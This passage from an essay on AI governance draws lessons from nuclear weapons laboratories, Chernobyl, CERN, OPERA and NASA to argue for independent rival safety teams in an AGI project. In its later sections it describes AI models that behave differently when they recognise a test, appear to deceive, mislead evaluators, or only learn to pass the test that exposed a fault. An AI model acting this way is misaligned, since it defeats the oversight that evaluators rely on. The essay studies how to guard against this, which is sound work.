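Outside experts can also work on classified material. JASON, a group made up mostly of university scientists with security clearances, has advised the American government on nuclear weapons and other subjects for decades. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' estimates of how long plutonium parts last, and the government released an unclassified summary. Its members have careers elsewhere, so they can disagree with officials without risking their livelihoods. But the group itself depends on government contracts. In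 2019 the Pentagon moved to end JASON's contract, and the group survived because the nuclear weapons agency took over as its sponsor. An AI project's evaluators would similarly be safer if several public bodies could appoint and pay them.

### Building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that secrecy would be dangerous however many developers there were. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he imagines a company that keeps its first AGI secret while the public knows only about older models. A small group of insiders would have to decide whether the system was aligned. They would be busy, under pressure and inclined to agree with one another, and most of the world's experts could not correct them because they would not know what the system was like. He also fears that secrecy would give those insiders far too much power.

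A monopoly makes this argument stronger. Today, if a developer hides a fault in its model, a competitor may build a similar model a few months later, find the same fault and report it publicly. If nobody else were allowed to build one, the developer could keep the fault secret for much longer.

The strongest reply is that openness helps thieves as well as critics, and if thieves stole the weights, the project could lose both its lead and any control over how people use the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack an AI developer and recommends reducing the number of people with access to the weights. Kokotajlo himself takes the danger seriously. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with four others, China steals the leading American company's weights.

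This is a good reason to lock up the weights, but outsiders can learn a great deal without them. They can read transcripts and training records, and test a model through a controlled connection that doesn't expose its weights. METR's questions about training prompted Anthropic's 2025 correction, and METR didn't need the weights to ask them.

Training methods are harder to disclose safely, because a full explanation of how a fault arose might also teach a competitor how to build a stronger model. A project could publish the evidence that a fault exists and give the training details only to scientists with clearances. Many experts could then judge how serious the fault was, though only a few could work on its cause. The risk of theft would be a much weaker reason to ban publication completely.

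### The fault in the shutdown system

The Soviet nuclear programme is a warning that a closed developer can find a fault and fail to fix it. The official account is *The Chernobyl Accident: Updating of INSAG-1* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, by an expert group that advised the IAEA.

To shut down an RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, operators lowered control rods that absorb neutrons. Each rod had a graphite section below the absorbing part. If a rod had been almost fully withdrawn, lowering it first replaced the water at the bottom of its channel with graphite. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction in that part of the core could briefly speed up. Under some conditions, an emergency shutdown could therefore cause a power surge.

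Engineers measured this effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, then part of the Soviet Union. The design organisation told other RBMK plants about it and said it would change the design, but did not make the changes. The plants' operating instructions also omitted the precautions it had recommended. According to INSAG-7, many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise, but almost exactly those conditions arose at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986.

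Chernobyl's operators also had not learned the causes of a 1975 accident at another RBMK reactor, near Leningrad. The programme had the expertise to find its faults, but it failed to act on what it found or tell the people who needed to know.

INSAG-1, the foreign experts' first report on Chernobyl, relied on what Soviet officials told them in 1986 and put most of the blame on the operators. The experts shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design only six years later, when they had more information. An AI evaluator who saw only what the developer chose to provide could misjudge a problem in the same way.

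The comparison is imperfect. An AI might behave better when it recognises a test, which a reactor cannot do, so an AI project's faults could be harder to find than the Soviet reactor's. On the other hand, an American or international project would probably have to answer to a free press and independent courts, as far as classification allowed, and the Soviet Union had neither. Competition also does not guarantee that outsiders will learn of a fault. General Motors had plenty of competitors, yet some of its employees knew about a faulty ignition switch for about a decade before the company began recalling cars in 2014.

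### The promoter as regulator

The United States had an open political system and still gave one body conflicting jobs. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. A 1954 law required the AEC to make nuclear weapons, encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants, and regulate those plants' safety.

In 1964 the AEC asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory to update a study of the worst possible reactor accident. The new estimates were worse, mainly because reactors had become larger, and the AEC chose not to publish them. It released the papers in 1973, after critics threatened to sue. In small-scale tests in Idaho, emergency cooling water had also failed to reach a model reactor core. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the government's own laboratories disclosed doubts about the AEC's emergency cooling rules.

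Congress split the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating civilian plants the following January, and a separate agency took over nuclear research and weapons.

The AEC's work on civilian power is an imperfect match for a single AI developer, because private companies built and ran the plants. The AEC was more like a supervisor they shared, and it wanted the industry to grow. The weapons plants are a closer match, since the government owned them and checked their safety itself. The 1974 law did not put them under the new regulator, and the government went on checking their safety itself, in secret.

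Congress created an independent safety board for the weapons plants in 1988. The board could inspect the plants and make recommendations but could not give them orders. The following June, FBI agents and environmental investigators raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, and its contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. A law that separated the regulation of AI from its promotion could likewise leave the government's own project without binding outside oversight if it covered only private companies.

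## Do checks inside one organisation work?

The American government checked its weapons plants badly, but it checked the weapon designs more carefully. From 1952 it paid two laboratories to compete, and they later began formally reviewing each other's work. CERN has a similar arrangement for its largest experiments. NASA instead relied on safety offices that depended on the programmes they checked.

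### Two weapons laboratories

Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs, and for its first nine years it had no American competitor. The government then founded a second laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was not doing enough to develop a hydrogen bomb. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a second laboratory also reduced the risk of groupthink and blind spots. Livermore's job was to pursue designs different from those at Los Alamos.

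Livermore's first few designs failed their tests in 1953 and 1954, but later ones were succeeding by 1955. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. When a weapon failed a test, they shared the results to find the flaw.

The two laboratories were real rivals even though they had the same sponsor and, for more than 50 years, the same manager, the University of California. Each had its own director, staff and technical approach. *Warhead politics*, a thesis on the laboratories, also points to congressional support for competition and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. An AI project could adopt a similar rule, because its teams might otherwise drift towards the same methods.

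The laboratories rarely reviewed each other's designs formally in those years, since a nuclear test would soon show whether a design worked. But Los Alamos did expose one serious mistake by showing that Livermore's x-ray laser was infeasible. In the 1980s Livermore was developing the laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, to shoot down missiles. Teller wrote to the government's chief arms negotiator, Paul Nitze, that one device the size of a desk could potentially destroy the entire Soviet land-based missile force.

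Some people at Livermore had doubts too. Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the laser, drafted a letter telling Nitze that such a weapon was very unlikely. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send it, and Woodruff didn't, according to *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO.

But the auditors also found that Woodruff had discussed Teller's claims with Nitze in person, that he and his colleagues had made many similar claims, and that Livermore's scientists disagreed about whether Teller was wrong. GAO's earlier report, *SDI Program* (1986), notes that Livermore's own scientists had questioned the accuracy of some test data. Livermore gave officials revised figures a month after its first briefing. So its staff could correct a measurement, but Woodruff deferred about contradicting a famous colleague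 in writing to his director, Batzel, who had no authority over the scientists at Los Alamos.

### Reviewing weapons that nobody can test

After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, its weapons laboratories could no longer find mistakes through test explosions, and they came to rely much more on reviewing each other's work. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how four Livermore teams assess four types of Los Alamos weapon every year. Each team gives preliminary findings to the technical staff at Los Alamos in April, briefs the director in August and delivers a written report in December. A separate red team, which challenges the laboratory's own assessment, interviews staff and reads drafts. Its members come from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, a third laboratory that makes the non-nuclear parts.

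The law behind this system, the U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress*, gives the teams from the other laboratory access to all the test data and requires them to do their own calculations and experiments. The director must summarise their findings in a report to the government. Cabinet secretaries can add comments, but they must send the report to the President "without change", according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, and the President forwards it to Congress. An unwelcome finding can therefore reach the President and Congress, although the director writes the summary and the public never sees it. A weakness of the law is that it requires red teams but allows the teams from the other laboratory without requiring them.

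The National Academies concluded in 2015 that peer review at the laboratories was healthy. Their committee looked for problems that review had missed and found no clear cases. This offers limited reassurance, because without nuclear tests a missed problem might stay hidden for decades. The committee also found few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course. It thought the greatest benefit might come from preparing for a review, since designers who recheck everything often find their own mistakes. Similarly, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a break-in that it had previously missed.

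Some of the case studies also showed that reviewers from inside a laboratory could be too close to the work to notice subtle weaknesses.

Competition was in much worse condition. The laboratories had not held a full design competition, one that ended in a prototype, since 1992. The committee expected that within about a decade they would have nobody left with hands-on experience of designing and testing a nuclear weapon. Paul Peercy, who co-chaired the study, told a House Armed Services Committee hearing, *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016), that the two laboratories' computer models produce different results, leaving open which one is right. He also acknowledged that some of the study's expert reviewers did not fully support its conclusions.

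One later contest, to design a more reliable warhead, produced new ideas. But the teams could not criticise each other's designs, or answer criticism, before presenting them to officials, and this caused deep resentment. The committee recommended that teams review each other's work first in future. An AI project that picked a winner between two safety teams without having them review each other's work could make the same mistake, because each team would have a reason to hide its weaknesses until the decision.

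Rivals can also become too friendly. In an article, Los Alamos National Laboratory describes its ties with Livermore as closer than ever. Close ties make it easier to share evidence, but in time they could make the two laboratories think alike.

### Two detectors at CERN

Two detectors, ATLAS and CMS, record proton collisions at different points on CERN's main particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. Scientists designed them partly so that each could check the other's conclusions, according to Symmetry's *Higgs-like particle*. They use different magnets and instruments, so a flaw in one design is unlikely to distort the other's results in the same way. Each belongs to a separate collaboration of thousands of physicists, most of whom work for universities and institutes, not for CERN.

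In December 2011 both detectors had hints of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had sought for decades. In an account published by CERN, the leaders of the two collaborations, Fabiola Gianotti and Joe Incandela, say they updated each other almost daily on the new data in 2012 but did not tell their colleagues what the other team had found. Only they and CERN's director-general knew both results. They wanted to prevent leaks and to stop the teams influencing each other.

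Each team also hid data from itself. According to Physics World, the physicists chose their methods using mass ranges where earlier work had ruled out the Higgs, and kept the remaining ranges hidden until the methods were set. They therefore could not adjust their methods to strengthen the hints seen in 2011. Secrecy between the teams was imperfect, because their members talked too often to keep everything confidential in the last days. On 4 July both teams announced strong evidence of a new particle at about the same mass.

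Agreement between the two detectors is not always proof. In 2015 both saw signs of a possible new particle with a mass of about 750 GeV, six times that of the Higgs. ATLAS's *High-mass di-photon resonances* (2016) gives a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that so large a signal would appear by chance at that exact mass. But ATLAS physicists had searched a wide range of masses, and the probability of a signal that large appearing by chance somewhere in the range was about 1 in 50.

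By August 2016 ATLAS had collected four times as much new data, and the signal was gone. CMS's new data also showed nothing unusual at that mass, according to Physics Today's *Prospective particle disappears in new LHC data*. Scientific American's *Hope for a New Particle Fizzles at the LHC* reports that the leader of ATLAS called it "a bit surprising" that both detectors had seen the fluctuation.

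AI safety teams that run hundreds of tests will sometimes flag the same harmless oddity by chance. They can guard against this by repeating the test on fresh examples before drawing a conclusion. The project should restrict the model while they retest.

### Faster than light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment at Gran Sasso in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN, 730 km away, appeared to have arrived 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. They could not find a mistake, so they published the result and invited others to look for one.

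OPERA's own team later identified a faulty optical fibre as a possible cause, according to Physics World's *Doubts grow over superluminal-neutrino result*. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) explains how a neighbouring experiment, LVD, then helped to confirm that OPERA's clock was wrong. An unusual dip in the mountain above let particles from space called muons travel sideways through both detectors, which were about 160 metres apart. If both clocks were right, the gap between a muon's two recorded times should have stayed the same from year to year.

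In about 1,200 days of data, the two teams found 306 such muons. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) reports that the gap had changed between August 2008 and December 2011 by about enough to explain the neutrinos' early arrival. The check did not use the neutrino beam or the distance from CERN, so errors in either could not have affected it. By June 2012, OPERA, LVD and two other Gran Sasso experiments had all measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light, according to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*.

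LVD's muon records were useful for checking OPERA's clock because a separate team had kept them, with separate equipment, for years before anyone knew there was a problem. An AI project could similarly have a second team keep its own records of what each model did. If the builders' monitoring turned out to be faulty, investigators could use those records to find out when the fault began and which models it affected.

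### Warnings at NASA

The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop rubber O-rings from sealing the rockets' joints. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Challenger launched at 36°F (2°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

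The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the President, found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing objections. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the conference call that night. At the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. In response, NASA created a safety office at headquarters that reported to the head of the agency.

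NASA's internal safety checks did not prevent the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During launch that January, a piece of foam from the fuel tank hit the shuttle's wing. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit to look for damage, but managers did not pursue their requests. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and its seven crew members died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had been expected to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. Safety staff attended important meetings but said little. They depended on the shuttle programme for resources and could not do detailed analyses of their own.

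The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer. In 2006, NASA passed much of the work to senior engineers at its space centres whose funding did not come from the programmes.

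The new system had an early test that June, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because foam might come off the tank again. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could take shelter in the International Space Station if the launch damaged the shuttle. The flight went well, though one safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right. Their objection reached the person making the decision, which had not happened with objections in 1986. Safety officials in an AI project could likewise object but not block a decision if the project's head could overrule them.

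### When extra safeguards backfire

Adding safeguards, such as another safety team, can make an organisation less safe. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan considers whether more guards would make nuclear sites safer, and describes three ways that adding them could backfire.

Several safeguards may fail from the same cause. Each of Challenger's booster joints had two O-rings, but the cold stiffened both. An extra safeguard can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, as when a new security guard steals. Every AI safety team needs access to the model, and some of the team's tests are dangerous, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. If three rival teams each ran such tests in their own sandbox, there would be three sandboxes to secure.

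People may also shirk when they think someone else will do the work. Suppose one careful safety team catches 60% of faults. Two equally careful teams would catch 84% if their mistakes were independent. But if each team relied on the other and caught less than about 37% on its own, the two together would catch fewer faults than the single careful team. The weapons laboratories reduce this risk by giving a named team responsibility for each weapon. An AI project could do the same for each model, and could plant faults to check whether every team was still looking.

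The third danger is that leaders take bigger risks because they feel protected. When Thiokol's managers changed their advice and recommended launching Challenger, they argued that the second O-ring would seal if the first did not. The head of an AI project might likewise cut testing time because three teams were now checking the model. The project could prevent this by setting its minimum testing time and deployment standard before adding any teams.

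Sagan's argument is mostly about safeguards that people add without considering how others will respond to them. He does not claim that redundancy never works.

### Conditions for useful rivals

The weapons laboratories, the physics experiments and NASA are too few and too different to prove a general rule. Still, they suggest four conditions under which rival teams are more likely to help:

1. The critics have their own budget and leaders.
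2. They can examine the same evidence as the builders.
3. They can publish a warning or take it over the builders' heads.
4. The sponsor can afford to wait while they investigate.

Teams that share everything may come to think alike. ATLAS and CMS avoided this by comparing results only after each had done its own analysis. Two AI safety teams could do the same, as long as one person outside both teams saw their results as they arrived and could act if any showed an urgent danger.

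The proposed AGI projects meet these conditions unevenly:

| Design | Own budget and leaders | Same evidence | Freedom to publish or escalate | Sponsor can bear delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC as a network | Independent scientific direction, but one authority | Doubtful, because of secrecy between teams | Very little | Yes, if the worldwide ban holds |
| Bengio: non-profit laboratories | Mostly | Mostly, since they share progress | Within the network only | Uncertain, since they may have to keep up with rogue AI |
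| Hastings-Woodhouse: national project | For auditors and the board, but no rival builders | Yes for the board | Strong channels to the board and President | Doubtful during a race with China |
| Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | Only if it hires two companies | Not guaranteed for member governments | Governments can object and vote | Better if it gains a large lead |
| Davidson: pre-training project | Yes | Only for models that the project shares | Yes, at the risk of losing early access | Not settled |

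None of the designs clearly meets all four. Hastings-Woodhouse's design has the best route for a warning, and Bengio's has the most independent teams. A project could combine the two by funding at least two groups that build their own models, letting them examine each other's, and sending their disagreements to a board that could stop the work.

The organisation would also have to keep funding both teams. Competition between the weapons laboratories faded after the government stopped asking for new warheads, even though nobody had decided that a second opinion was worthless. Any rule that reserves computing power for a second family of models should therefore give its team enough to keep building models, because staff who only review others' work may gradually lose the skills that make their reviews useful.

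### How AI differs from a physics experiment

Unlike a neutrino, whose speed doesn't depend on whether someone is timing it, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Collecting more data from the same kind of test might therefore only produce the same misleading result. Rival safety teams would need to use different kinds of test, including some that closely resemble ordinary use.

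Physicists also have a theory that predicts what they should see if there is no new particle. Nobody has a similar theory of how often an aligned model should appear to deceive people. One team might dismiss apparent deception in 2% of runs as confusion while another wants to halt the project. If the teams agreed on a threshold before testing, the builders could not argue for a higher one after seeing the result.

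Researchers also use AI in their work. If both teams used the same misaligned model to write their tests and read their transcripts, it could mislead them both, which is another reason to keep a second family of models.

Repairs to an AI model are also harder to trust than repairs to physics equipment. After the OPERA team fixed its timing equipment, it could measure the neutrinos again in the same way. But if developers train a model until it passes the test that exposed a fault, the model may have learned only to pass that test. A rival team should keep some of its tests secret from the people who train the model, and use them to check whether the repair worked.
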